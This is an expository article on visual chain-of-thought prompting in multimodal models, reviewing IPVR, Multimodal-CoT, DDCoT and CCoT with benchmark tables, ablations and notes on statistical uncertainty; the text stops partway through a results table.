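# Visual chain-of-thought prompting and sketch-based reasoning in multimodal models

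## Chain-of-thought prompting and what changes when the question includes an image

Visual chain-of-thought prompting is a group of methods for improving a multimodal model's answers to questions about images. A multimodal model here is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. The prompt asks for intermediate steps before the answer: a description of the relevant part of the picture, a list of the objects in it, or an enlarged or marked-up copy that goes back to the model as another image. Most of these methods date from 2023 or later. They extend chain-of-thought prompting, which researchers developed in 2022 for text-only problems. Researchers still disagree about how much the extra steps help, partly because "help" can mean several things.

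### Steps before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, and on whatever the model has already written. A model that writes out some arithmetic before giving a number can therefore use that arithmetic as well as the question.

Wei, Wang and colleagues turned this into a technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). Their few-shot prompt opens with a few solved examples, usually eight, each with a question, a chain of thought (the intermediate steps) and an answer. The new question comes last, and the model continues the pattern. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that contained only questions and answers, the model answered 27. After examples with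 reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems, the technique raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B model from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than with examples without reasoning.

The zero-shot form needs no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. They then sent the question and the model's text back with a second prompt, such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the final answer. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, this raised the score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and on MultiArith, an easier arithmetic benchmark, from 17.7% to 78.7%. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher, at 48.7%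 and 93.0%. The sentence brought no gain on two commonsense benchmarks, and on one of them the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Developers have since trained models to write long chains of thought unprompted, so the sentence matters less now than in 2022.

### How an image becomes tokens

A language model does its computing on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. For text, it looks up one vector for each token. For images, the usual design puts two more networks in front of the language model, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, describe the path. A visual encoder, which its makers have already trained on images, cuts the picture into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each. A connector then converts these vectors to the length that the language model requires, sometimes merging neighbours on the way. In symbols:

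output = LM(C(E(image)), T(question))

Here E is the encoder, C the connector, T the lookup for text and LM the language model, which receives the image vectors and the text vectors as one sequence. The connector's output vectors are called image tokens. Among the models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-VL's connector reduced 576 patch vectors to 144 image tokens, and Idefics2's reduced 576 to 64. Some newer models drop the encoder and pass patches almost directly to the language model. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) found that such models needed more training compute to match the usual design on image tasks, though the margin shrank as compute grew.

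Companies publish the image token limits of their commercial models. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, Claude models use one token for each block of 28×28 pixels, so a 1000×1000 image takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Larger images are scaled down to fit a limit. Models before Claude 4.7 reduce a 3840×2160 screenshot to 1456×819, which makes a letter 20 pixels high less than 8 pixels high. Later models reduce it to 2576×1449. OpenAI uses 32-pixel patches. At the "high" detail setting, GPT-6 Astra uses at most 2,500 patches, so it reduces a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600. Both companies warn that their models may count objects only approximately.

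### Why a text-only chain goes wrong

The simplest way to apply chain-of-thought prompting to images is to leave it unchanged, so that the model encodes the picture and then writes its steps in words. *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* (Su, Xia and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this text-only chain of thought. The encoder processes the image once and produces a fixed set of features *v*. Each new token then depends on the question, the text so far and *v*. The model can use *v* at any step, but it cannot get any information from the image that *v* lacks.

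The details missing from *v* can be quite ordinary. *ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026) uses a photograph in which a person's left shoe, 63 pixels wide, has four white stripes. Qwen3.8's encoder gives one token to each 32×32 block, so the stripes fell across two tokens, and the model counted three. When the photograph was enlarged fourfold, the stripes spread over eight tokens and the model counted four. It also counted four when given an enlarged crop of the shoe. Neither operation adds information, since every stripe was there in the original pixels. Enlarging the whole photograph took no reasoning steps, so when a method that crops images improves accuracy, some of the gain may come from higher resolution.

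Some failures of this kind start after the encoder. The same team placed rows of 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip that became ten image tokens. A linear classifier recovered the exact count from those tokens every time. The language model gave the right count in at least 93% of cases when there were fewer shapes than tokens, but in none when there were more. So even when the language model answered wrongly, the tokens it received contained the count.

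The evidence against the connector is more mixed. Li and colleagues found that 40 to 60% of an image's nearest neighbours changed after the connector. For Qwen2.5-VL the figure was nearly 90%, yet its vectors were better at matching photographs of birds after the connector than before, so a change in neighbours does not prove damage. They also trained networks to rebuild the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. In one example, the model LLaVA answered "What is the fifth number?" incorrectly, and several of the patches that held the answer were among the hardest to rebuild.

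When a model misreads an image at one step of a text-only chain, the later steps reason from that wrong premise. *ThinkWise* (2026) calls this a perception error. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the wrong answers of Vision-R1, a multimodal model trained to reason at length. Perception errors made up 55% and logical errors 33%. They also cut chains short at various points and forced an answer. Accuracy rose over the early part of the chain and then levelled off or fell, by more than two points on two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail. About a third of the perception errors disappeared at some earlier stopping point. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is generous, because a question counted as recoverable if any one of several early answers was right.

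Their explanation is that the model gives less weight to image tokens as its own text gets longer, an effect they call visual forgetting. Reinserting the image at four points in the chain raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. This supports the explanation, but so small a gain must have left most of the perception errors uncorrected, so forgetting seems to be one of several causes.

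Perception is not always the main source of error. *MMR-Life (2026)*, a benchmark of everyday questions that each involve several images, attributes 32% of the errors of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to reasoning and only 12% to perception. Those models were stronger than Vision-R1 and the questions were different, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the reversal.

### One question, worked three ways

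Suppose a photograph shows a table laid for five. Four of the plates have a knife and a fork, but the fifth, half hidden behind a jug, has only a knife. If a model is asked whether every guest has a fork and responds without intermediate steps, it could easily answer yes, because laid tables usually have forks.

A reasoning step in plain text might read, "There are five plates with cutlery beside each, so every guest has a fork." The remark about cutlery is true, but the reasoning fails because "cutlery" doesn't distinguish forks from other utensils, and the question depends on that distinction. A more specific sentence would have kept it, but nothing in a text-only step ensures this. Some methods in this family, including IPVR (2023), therefore also check the text against the image.

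A step as a structured list looks more like this:

- plate 1: fork on the left, knife on the right
- plates 2, 3 and 4: the same
- plate 5: knife on the right, nothing on the left

Such a list of objects, their attributes and the relations between them is a scene graph. A typical procedure, which follows the CCoT method, uses two prompts, and *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) prints both. The first asks for the objects, attributes and relationships relevant to the question. The second supplies the finished list alongside the image and asks for the answer. The list has an entry for each plate, so it can record a missing fork. But the model writes those entries from the same image tokens it would use to answer directly. If those tokens represent the fifth place setting poorly, the list may well include a fork that isn't in the photograph.

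A reasoning step can also be a new picture. For example, a program can crop the area around the fifth plate, enlarge it and pass it to the model as a second image, or draw a numbered box around every plate and fork. In Visual Sketchpad, from 2024, the model writes the drawing code itself. The intermediate image gives the model new image tokens, which a step written as a sentence or a list cannot do. It also introduces new ways to fail. Su and colleagues describe a model that tries to identify a product's material, zooms in on the wooden table underneath by mistake, and then coherently describes the wood grain.

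Reasoning with pictures also takes more tokens. In *Visual Thoughts*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared these families, treating edited images and newly generated images as separate forms. Responses with a plain description averaged 139 text tokens, while those with an edited image averaged 92 text tokens and more than 1,100 image tokens.

Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary for visual chain of thought. In the broad sense, a visual chain of thought has at least one step that gathers, structures or draws visual information. But Visual CoT is also the name of a 2024 dataset and method in which the steps are rationales (short texts that give reasons) tied to boxes in the image. *Machine Mental Imagery* (2025) contrasts that work with a method that inserts image crops between sentences, and with its own system, Mirage, whose visual steps are latent tokens, which are vectors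 that are never turned into a viewable image. Su and colleagues use "visual chain of thought" for the ability to query, alter or generate images while reasoning, and prefer the label "thinking with images". Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Seen, Imagining the Beyond*, call much the same thing "image-grounded chain-of-thought". Works that share a label may use very different methods, and a result about latent tokens does not carry over to crops.

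### Four meanings of "reliable"

In the plainest sense, chain-of-thought prompting helps if the model gets more answers right with the steps than without them. Most papers report this, but it doesn't show how the model reached its answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence.

A reasoning step is grounded when it agrees with what the image shows. If plate 5 has no fork, the step "Plate 5 has a fork" is ungrounded, even if the final answer is right. Grounding is easier to check when steps mark locations in the image. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (2026), for instance, the model attaches a point or a box to the objects it mentions, and a scoring program can compare these with the true locations.

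Dependence is the degree to which the answer changes when someone removes or falsifies a step. Papers often call it faithfulness, and *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) requires that both the textual and the visual steps be causally relevant to the answer. Researchers can test for dependence with an ablation, which removes part of the method, or an intervention, which deliberately alters a step. In early ablations on text, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, or write the reasoning after the answer. Both versions scored about the same as no reasoning, so the gain from chain-of-thought prompting came from words written before the answer. Visual steps do not always pass such tests. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros and Gonçalves (2026) replaced latent tokens with uninformative dummies, and accuracy did not change.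 Dependence does not guarantee a correct answer, since a model can follow a false scene graph to a false answer.

Stability means that a result holds across tasks, models and wordings. Chain of thought was fairly stable on text. Wei and colleagues had three people write the example chains independently, and every set beat the baseline by a wide margin. Results with images have been less stable. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested 22 models on 12 multimodal tasks and concluded that chain of thought is "not a free lunch". In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, the ranking of the families depends on the model. Generated images gave LLaVA-1.5-7B its best average (42.3%, against 38.6% with plain descriptions) but gave Qwen2-VL-7B the worst average of any visual step (58.1%, against 59.8%).

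Gaps of that size call for some arithmetic. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly how far the score would move if researchers drew another *n* questions of the same kind. If a model answers 90 of 150 questions correctly, *p* is 0.60 and the standard error is √(0.24/150) = 0.04, or four points. Two standard errors either way gives a range from 52% to 68%. With 1,500 questions and the same accuracy, the standard error falls to 1.3 points.

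Suppose a rival method scores 64% on the same 150 questions. Because both methods answered the same questions, the comparison depends only on those that only one method got right. If the rival alone was right on 15 and the original alone on 9, the gap is four percentage points with a standard error of about 3.2, so the rival may be no better.

The formula is crude when *p* is close to 0 or 1. If 2 of 50 chains are faulty, the rate is 4% with a standard error of 2.8 points, so a range of two standard errors extends below zero. The formula also accounts only for the random choice of test questions. Rewording the prompt, or rerunning a model that samples its words at random, can change the score too.

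## Text reasoning checked against the image: IPVR and its contemporaries, 2023

In 2021 the strongest language models accepted only text, so a photograph had to be described in words before one could answer questions about it. *An Empirical Study of GPT-3 for Few-Shot Knowledge-Based VQA* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2021) introduced PICa, a method that uses this approach for visual question answering (VQA). A captioning model writes a sentence about the image, and a tagging service can add a list of the things in it. GPT-3 then receives a short instruction, up to 16 solved examples, the caption and the question. In one case the caption describes people with umbrellas in a parking lot as it snows, and the question is what the warmest temperature is at which this weather can happen. GPT-3 answers 32 degrees, which is not visible in the image.

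Yang and colleagues tested PICa on OK-VQA, a benchmark whose 14,055 questions about photographs require outside knowledge. Several people answered each question in advance, and an answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it. PICa scored 48.0%, against 39.4% for the best system trained on the benchmark. Without captions it still scored 30.1%, so a good part of the score came from the questions and the solved examples.

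### What a question-blind caption misses

The captioner is not given the question, so GPT-3 can only guess when the question concerns something the caption leaves out. For a photograph of a snowboarder in a red jacket, the caption was "A man flying through the air while riding a snowboard", and GPT-3 gave the jacket's colour as black. It also miscounted giraffes. Some of its correct answers were guesses too, such as calling a bedroom's walls white when the caption gave no colour.

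On VQAv2, a benchmark about visible details, PICa scored 56.1%, while a model trained on the task with image features scored 73.8%. When Yang and colleagues replaced the automatic captions with five human-written ones per image, PICa's score rose only to 59.7%.

One remedy is to tailor the caption to the question, as *GeReA* (2024) and several other later methods do. IPVR, from January 2023, keeps the general caption but lets the language model request further descriptions.

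### The see, think and confirm loop

In *See, Think, Confirm*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built the Interactive Prompting Visual Reasoner (IPVR) from four existing models without further training. An object detector finds things in the image and BLIP writes captions. OPT-66B, an openly available language model with 66 billion parameters, does the reasoning. CLIP compares images with sentences by mapping both into a shared vector space. Their example is a photograph of a meal with the question "Which food item is the knife for?"

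1. The detector, which recognises 1,595 kinds of object, lists what it finds: meat, a knife, beans, plates, a napkin. BLIP captions the whole image as "A close up of a plate of food on a table."
2. OPT-66B reads the question and the list and picks the most relevant object. It can output only names on the list. Over successive rounds it picks the knife and the meat.
3. A program crops the image around that object, with a margin, and BLIP captions the crop. The meat yields "There are some pieces of meat on the plate." While BLIP writes, a further model steers it towards wordings that resemble the question.
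4. OPT-66B reads eight solved examples, the general caption, the regional captions so far and any rationale from an earlier round. It answers "meat".
5. OPT-66B continues the text and gives a reason: "the knife is for cutting the meat".
6. CLIP measures how well this rationale matches the image. If the score exceeds a threshold, the rationale joins the prompt for the next round.
7. If the answer equals the previous round's answer, the loop stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2 with the next object, for at most five rounds.

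The score in step 6 is the cosine similarity

cos(t, v) = t · v / (‖t‖ ‖v‖)

where t is CLIP's vector for the rationale and v its vector for the image. It runs from −1 to 1, and higher means a closer match.

Steps 2 and 3 address PICa's weakness, because the question now determines which part of the image BLIP describes. But OPT-66B still receives the description as text, so if BLIP's caption leaves out that the meat has already been cut, OPT-66B cannot get that detail from the image.

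### Results with OPT-66B

Chen and colleagues rebuilt PICa with OPT-66B, so that it used the same language model as IPVR, and added a baseline with text-only chain of thought. They tested on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, a newer benchmark of the same type that also includes human-written rationales.

| Method (all with OPT-66B) | A-OKVQA validation | A-OKVQA test | OK-VQA test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPVR | 46.4 | 46.0 | 44.6 |
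| PICa | 42.4 | 43.8 | 42.9 |
| Text-only chain of thought | 41.5 | 43.7 | 38.1 |

The A-OKVQA test scores deserve the most weight because the test set is larger. It has at least 6,000 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.6 points, compared with about 1.6 for the roughly 1,000 validation questions. Both standard errors are approximate because the scoring gives partial credit. On the test set, IPVR leads PICa by 2.2 points and chain of thought by 2.3, roughly half its validation leads of 4.0 and 4.9.

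OK-VQA has no rationales to use as examples, so Chen and colleagues removed the confirm step and did not test the full method on that benchmark. The 1.7-point lead over PICa there comes from the regional captions alone. The chain-of-thought baseline had to use example rationales from A-OKVQA, which may explain its low score.

Chen and colleagues write that their text-only chain-of-thought baseline produces the rationale before the answer, but the sample prompt in their supplement puts the answer first: "The answer is knife. A pizza cutter cuts pizza." If the experiments used that prompt, the baseline answered directly and then explained its answer. Wei and colleagues had found that reasoning placed after the answer brings no gain on text problems, and this baseline does score about the same as PICa on A-OKVQA. IPVR may therefore have beaten a weaker method than text-only chain of thought.

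IPVR also calls the language model more often than the baselines do. It needed 2.27 rounds per question on average, and each round takes one call to choose an object and five to answer, since the method runs five prompts with different solved examples and keeps the most probable answer. That makes 2.27 × 6 = 13.62 calls per question. To match this, Chen and colleagues gave each baseline 14 prompts instead of five. On A-OKVQA validation, PICa fell from 42.4 to 41.9 and chain of thought rose from 41.5 to 42.1, so both still trailed IPVR. The researchers think PICa fell because filling 14 prompts with eight examples each meant including training questions that were not very similar to the test question.

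The average of 2.27 rounds also implies that at least 73% of questions stopped as early as possible. There is no answer before round 1 to compare with, so the earliest possible stop is after round 2, when OPT-66B has given the same answer twice in a row.

On the multiple-choice form of A-OKVQA, IPVR's lead over chain of thought shrinks to half a point on validation (48.6 against 48.1) and two points on test (47.6 against 45.6). Chen and colleagues attribute this to OPT-66B, which they found poor at choosing among options. With GPT-3 in its place, IPVR scored 58.7 on validation and 57.5 on test, so the choice of language model mattered far more in this setting than the loop.

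### Which parts did the work

*Visual Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Knowledge-Based Visual Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a revised version of the paper, appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2024. It renames the method VCTP but keeps the same three stages and OPT-66B scores. It also reports the ablations as numbers, all on the A-OKVQA validation set.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
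| Full method | 46.41 |
| No choice of object, no regional captions | 43.48 |
| Regional caption of a random object | 43.21 |
| No rationale | 45.54 |
| Random rationale from the training set | 44.53 |
| No CLIP check | 45.82 |
| One round only | 44.68 |
| Random caption in place of the general caption | 38.98 |
| Best object, chosen with knowledge of the answer | 47.72 |

Most of IPVR's gain over PICa, about 2.9 points, comes from the regional captions. They help only when OPT-66B chooses the region, since captioning a random region works no better than captioning none. The rationale adds 0.9 points and the CLIP check 0.6, or about nine and six more correct answers on 1,000 questions, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

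Replacing the general caption with a random one causes the largest loss, 7.4 points. IPVR therefore still relies heavily on the caption it inherited from PICa, which doesn't depend on the question. Perfect object selection would add only 1.3 points, so most of the remaining errors must come from the captions or from OPT-66B.

The CLIP check looks even weaker given its threshold, which Chen and colleagues set to 0 and report worked well. *CLIPScore* (2021), which uses CLIP to grade captions, measured cosine similarities on four collections of images and text and never found a negative one. It used a slightly different version of CLIP, but if IPVR's version behaves similarly, the check accepts practically every rationale, and the 0.6 points need some other explanation. Chen and colleagues credit the check with keeping misleading rationales out of the prompt, and a count of the rejected rationales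 would show whether it did.

A higher threshold would not fully solve the problem either. CLIP scores a whole sentence against a whole image, and many of IPVR's rationales are general knowledge. "Sofa and coffee table are usually located in the living room" is true whatever the photograph shows. A false sentence that names the right objects would probably score about as well as a true one. Later work checks more finely. *CoRGI* (2025), for example, looks for visual evidence for each reasoning step separately.

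### "Total transparency and trustworthiness"

Both versions of the paper claim that the method offers "total transparency and trustworthiness of the whole reasoning process". This is partly right, because OPT-66B never receives the image and all its information about the picture is in the prompt, where anyone can read it. Some errors are therefore easy to trace, and few multimodal models allow failures of perception to be separated so clearly from failures of reasoning. In one failure, the answer depended on a pacifier that was missing from the detector's list. In another, the prompt contained enough information, but OPT-66B still answered wrongly.

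OPT-66B writes the rationale after the answer, so in round 1 the rationale cannot have influenced the answer it explains. It can influence round 2, and the ablations suggest that it does, since a random rationale leaves accuracy a point lower than no rationale. But a rationale written to justify "meat" makes "meat" more likely in the next round, and the loop stops as soon as two answers agree. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is correct.

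In one published failure, the system was asked about the shape of a chocolate donut and answered "round", with the rationale that the donut is round and has a hole in the middle. The annotators had mostly described it as a person or a gingerbread man. In another, the system was asked for the favourite colour of someone whose bedroom is in the photograph and answered "blue", because the person "has a blue blanket and pillow". The annotators said purple. Neither the general caption nor the regional captions had mentioned a colour, so OPT-66B made up the evidence, which would seem quite convincing to someone who read only the rationale.

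Chen and colleagues evaluated the rationales by comparing them with the human-written ones in A-OKVQA. IPVR scored 14.34 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and the chain-of-thought baseline scored 14.19. On similarity of meaning, they scored 81.22 and 80.92 respectively. Both results are practically ties. Neither metric measures whether a rationale is true of the image or helps a reader spot a wrong answer, as trustworthiness would require.

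In early 2023, IPVR's extra steps did not make up for its weaker language model on OK-VQA. IPVR scored 44.6 with OPT-66B, while PICa scored 48.0 by giving GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, a caption generated without reference to the question. Because PICa had both a larger model and twice as many examples (16 versus eight), the comparison does not show that IPVR's loop is useless.

### The 2024 results with Llama-2

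The AAAI version adds a run with Llama-2-70B, a newer open language model. The method scored 50.5 on A-OKVQA validation, 54.4 on the A-OKVQA test set and 54.9 on OK-VQA, up from 46.4, 46.0 and 44.6 with OPT-66B. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method benefits from stronger models, and the system as a whole clearly does. But they ran PICa and chain of thought only with OPT-66B. PICa might have gained as much with Llama-2, so the results don't show how much of the ten-point gain on OK-VQA came from the loop.

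In *Rationale-guided Prompting for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-7B write a rationale before the answer. Adding this step to three different captioning and example-selection set-ups raised scores on the two benchmarks by 1.0 to 1.4 points, slightly more than the 0.9 in IPVR's ablation. Their best system scored 55.4 on OK-VQA, about the same as VCTP with a model ten times the size, but it relied on question-aware captions and a visual question answering model trained on the benchmark.

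Their examples also show that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning. For a photograph of a dog on a car's dashboard, the model correctly answered "afternoon", but its stated reason was that "cars are typically used for driving during the daytime".

The supplement to the 2024 paper also compares GPT-4 used directly, which scored 55.6, with GPT-4 inside VCTP, which scored 71.2. The test had only 25 questions, so the gap comes to roughly four answers, and the standard error of the lower score is about ten points. In a 200-question comparison with Prophet, a method that gives GPT-3 a list of candidate answers, the result was 55.1 against 54.4, a difference of one or two answers.

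### Multimodal-CoT: training on rationales, with the image

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (February 2023), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write rationales and gave it the image as vectors instead of captions. Their main benchmark, ScienceQA from *Learn to Explain* (2022), has about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, many with pictures, and a written explanation for each answer. Chain of thought had already brought modest gains on ScienceQA, 1.2 points for GPT-3 and 4.0 for a smaller model trained on the task.

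Zhang and colleagues began with a text-only model of about 200 million parameters. Chain of thought lowered its score from 81.63%, when it was trained to answer directly, to 69.32%, when it was trained to write a rationale before the answer. None of the outputs came near the length limit, so an earlier explanation for such drops, that the model runs out of room before it reaches the answer, does not account for this one.

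They then split the job between two models, one to write the rationale and one to read it and answer. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 78.57%, but still fell short of answering directly. To find out why, they read 50 of the wrong answers. In 28 of them (56%), the model had invented something about the picture in its rationale. One question showed two magnets and asked whether they would attract. The model wrote that the south pole of one was closest to the south pole of the other, and concluded that they would repel. The picture showed a north pole facing a south pole. The reasoning was sound, but the model had no access to the picture and had made up the missing detail.

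Adding a caption to the text raised the score only to 79.37%. Adding image features raised it to 85.31% and corrected 17 of the 28 invented rationales. The final design is

R = F₁(X, V)

A = F₂(X ∘ R, V)

where X is the question with its context and options, V the image features, R the rationale, A the answer, and ∘ joins two texts. F₁ and F₂ have the same architecture, but Zhang and colleagues trained them separately, F₁ on human-written rationales and F₂ on answers. Both receive the image, so the answering model can still consult it if the rationale is wrong.

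Within each model, an attention layer computes for every text token a weighted mix of the image patches. A gate then decides how much of that mix to let in:

λ = sigmoid(W₁H + W₂G)

output = (1 − λ)H + λG

Here H holds the text vectors, G holds the matching mixes of image patches, and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Each value of λ lies between 0 and 1. When λ is near 0, the model keeps the text vector and uses almost none of the image.

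The ablations allow a comparison that separates the effect of the image from the effect of the rationale.

| | Direct answer | Rationale, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 81.63 | 78.57 |
| With image features | 82.62 | 85.31 |

Without the image, the rationale cost three points. With it, the rationale gained 2.7. The image features on their own, with a direct answer, were worth only one point. For this model at least, a chain of thought paid off only when the model that wrote it had access to the picture. The larger version, with 738 million parameters, gained more from the two stages, going from 84.56% to 90.45%, above the human average of 88.40%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 91.68%, a figure that *Multi-modal Latent Space Learning for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) and others quote.)

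Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors made by the finished system and classed 80% as failures of commonsense knowledge. That category includes mistakes in reading maps and counting objects, which look more like failures of perception. Another 14% were contradictions within the reasoning. In the remaining 6%, the rationale was correct or empty but the answer was wrong.

The paper also compares Multimodal-CoT directly with IPVR on the multiple-choice form of A-OKVQA. Multimodal-CoT scored 50.57 and IPVR with OPT-66B scored 48.6. The same small model without image features scored 47.86, less than a point behind IPVR, although IPVR had a detector, a captioner and a language model some 300 times larger. The small models had trained on the benchmark and IPVR had not, so the result reflects the benchmark as much as IPVR. Many of the benchmark's questions must be answerable from the text and the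 options alone. The comparison leaves out IPVR's GPT-3 run, which scored 58.7.

It is less clear how well the design works beyond its training data. Without further training, it scored 28.7% on MMMU, a broad test of multimodal reasoning. That matched some models more than ten times its size, but GPT-4V scored 56.8%. In *Cross Domain Evaluation of Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of different datasets*, Tiwari, Maheshwari and Agarwal (2025) still described its generality across domains as underexplored, and set out to test it on commonsense questions and charts.

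### DDCoT: one model reasons, another looks

*DDCoT* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2023), short for duty-distinct chain of thought, returns to prompting. It reports that a language model invents more when it gets a little visual information than when it gets none. Given only the caption "a food web" and a question about the diagram, the model wrote that "the primary consumers are the zooplankton and the kelp", though the caption named no organisms. Human raters scored rationales written without visual information 0.883 for authenticity, and those written from a caption 0.602. A likely reason is that a caption leads the model to describe the picture without giving it enough information to do so.

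DDCoT prompts the language model to mark the questions it cannot answer without the image. Suppose the question is whether two magnets in a picture will attract. ChatGPT first breaks this into simpler questions, such as what opposite poles do and which poles face each other in the picture. The prompt tells it to assume that it has no information about the picture and to answer "Uncertain" wherever it would need some. It answers the question about opposite poles but writes "Uncertain" for the one about the picture, and BLIP-2, a model that answers simple questions about images, supplies the missing answer. ChatGPT then reads all the answers, with a warning that some may be wrong, and writes the rationale. A model answers the original question after the rationale is written, whereas IPVR generates the answer first.

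On ScienceQA, DDCoT with GPT-3 scored 78.09% without solved examples, and ordinary chain of thought with examples scored 75.17%. With ChatGPT, the scores were 80.15% and 78.31%. On questions with a picture, DDCoT gained 2.5 points with GPT-3 and 4.6 with ChatGPT.

Zheng and colleagues also used the rationales to train a small model the size of Multimodal-CoT's base version. In their comparison, it reached 87.34%, while Multimodal-CoT, which was trained on human rationales, reached 84.91%. When they trained on two of the three school subjects and tested on the third, DDCoT's lead grew to between 9.6 and 15.5 points. Learning to imitate human explanations in one subject apparently helps little in another, whereas ChatGPT has knowledge of all three.

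The ablations also used the small model, and their informative scores are those on questions with pictures. The model scored 75.16% with no rationale and 75.06% with a "let's think step by step" rationale written without the image. Dividing the work between the language model and BLIP-2 raised the score to 78.19%. Adding the instruction to say "Uncertain", which takes only a few lines in a prompt, gave the largest gain, to 83.34%. Without the final joint reasoning, in which ChatGPT can overrule BLIP-2, the score dropped to 77.49%, which suggests that BLIP-2's answers contain a fair number of errors.

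Raters also scored DDCoT's rationales higher for correctness, at 86% against 68% for Multimodal-CoT's. Multimodal-CoT scored far higher on single-word BLEU, at 0.970 against 0.147, because it had trained on explanations from the same benchmark and reproduced their phrasing. BLEU is evidently a poor measure of rationale quality, so IPVR's rationales may have been better than its baseline's even though the two tied on BLEU.

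DDCoT's rationales can improve or harm the answer. ChatGPT could identify the main nutrients in pictured foods unaided, but got the question wrong when Zheng and colleagues gave it a rationale stating that oranges are a good source of fats. Good rationales raised the ScienceQA score of MiniGPT-4, an early multimodal model that receives the image itself, from 44.71% to 55.67%. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that invented details remain, especially when a question ties the picture closely to a passage of text. The method also depends on the language model to ask the right sub-questions, because BLIP-2 provides only the information it is asked for. CCoT, which its makers compared with DDCoT, uses a single multimodal model to list the relevant objects and relations instead of asking sub-questions.

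## Scene graphs as the reasoning step: CCoT, from 2023

Multimodal models often identify the objects in an image correctly but get the relations between them wrong. Drawing on earlier studies, Mitra, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe this in *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* as viewing an image as a "bag of objects". In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, had to choose between two captions for a photograph of a bottle in water, and it picked the one with the water in the bottle. Recognising the two objects is not enough to choose correctly, because both captions mention them.

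The photograph comes from Winoground, a benchmark of 400 hand-made sets. Each set has two images and two captions, and the captions use much the same words in a different order. A set counts towards the text score if the model picks the right caption for both images, towards the image score if it picks the right image for both captions, and towards the group score if it does all of this. A model that tossed a coin for every choice would get 25%, 25% and about 6%. (The supplement to the paper calls the group score an average of the other two, but GPT-4V's scores of 60.3, 45.3 and 33.5 rule that out.)

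A model that recognizes only the objects tends to give both images the same caption, and then it scores no points. For example, given two photographs of a pot and a watering can, LLaVA-1.5 said both times that the watering can was larger.

### From image to graph to answer

Compositional chain of thought (CCoT) is the two-prompt procedure from the table-setting example. In full, the prompts are:

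P₁ = [image] [task] [request for a scene graph]

P₂ = [image] [scene graph] [context sentence] [task] [answer format]

The request in P₁ specifies JSON, a text format that stores data in labelled fields. P₁ includes the task because a graph of everything in a photograph would contain much that is irrelevant to the question. The model's reply goes into P₂, where the context sentence reads "Use the image and scene graph as context and answer the following question:". On multiple-choice benchmarks, the answer format is an instruction to reply with the option's letter. Unlike DDCoT, the method needs no second model. It also needs no solved examples or training.

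For the bottle photograph, the graph might look like this:

```
{
  "objects": [
    {"name": "bottle", "attributes": ["plastic", "closed"]},
    {"name": "water", "attributes": ["rippled"]}
  ],
  "relationships": [
    {"subject": "bottle", "relation": "floating in", "object": "water"}
  ]
}
```

P₂ then gives the model this graph, the photograph and the two captions. The graph has the bottle as the subject and the water as the object it floats in, which fits "a bottle is in water" and not "water is in a bottle". The graph for the other photograph in the set would list the same two things, but with the water as the subject and the bottle as the object. To fill in those two fields, the model has to choose which thing is inside the other before it answers.

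With CCoT, LLaVA-1.5 got the bottle right and gave different answers for the two watering-can photographs. It still failed on a pair of photographs of a masked and an unmasked wrestler, answering both times that the masked one hits the unmasked one.

### Results for four models

Mitra and colleagues compared CCoT with two baselines on three open models and GPT-4V. In one baseline the model answers directly, and in the other it gets the zero-shot prompt "Let's think step by step", with a small change to the sentence that extracts the answer. The benchmarks included SEEDBench and MMBench, which are broad multiple-choice tests, and WHOOPS!, which contains questions about images that defy common sense.

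| Model | Prompt | SEEDBench images | MMBench | WHOOPS! | Winoground image | Winoground group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-13B | Direct | 48.2 | 36.0 | 48.3 | 13.3 | 4.5 |
| | Step by step | 37.6 | 25.3 | 43.4 | 14.8 | 6.0 |
| | CCoT | 56.9 | 40.3 | 62.9 | 27.0 | 11.5 |
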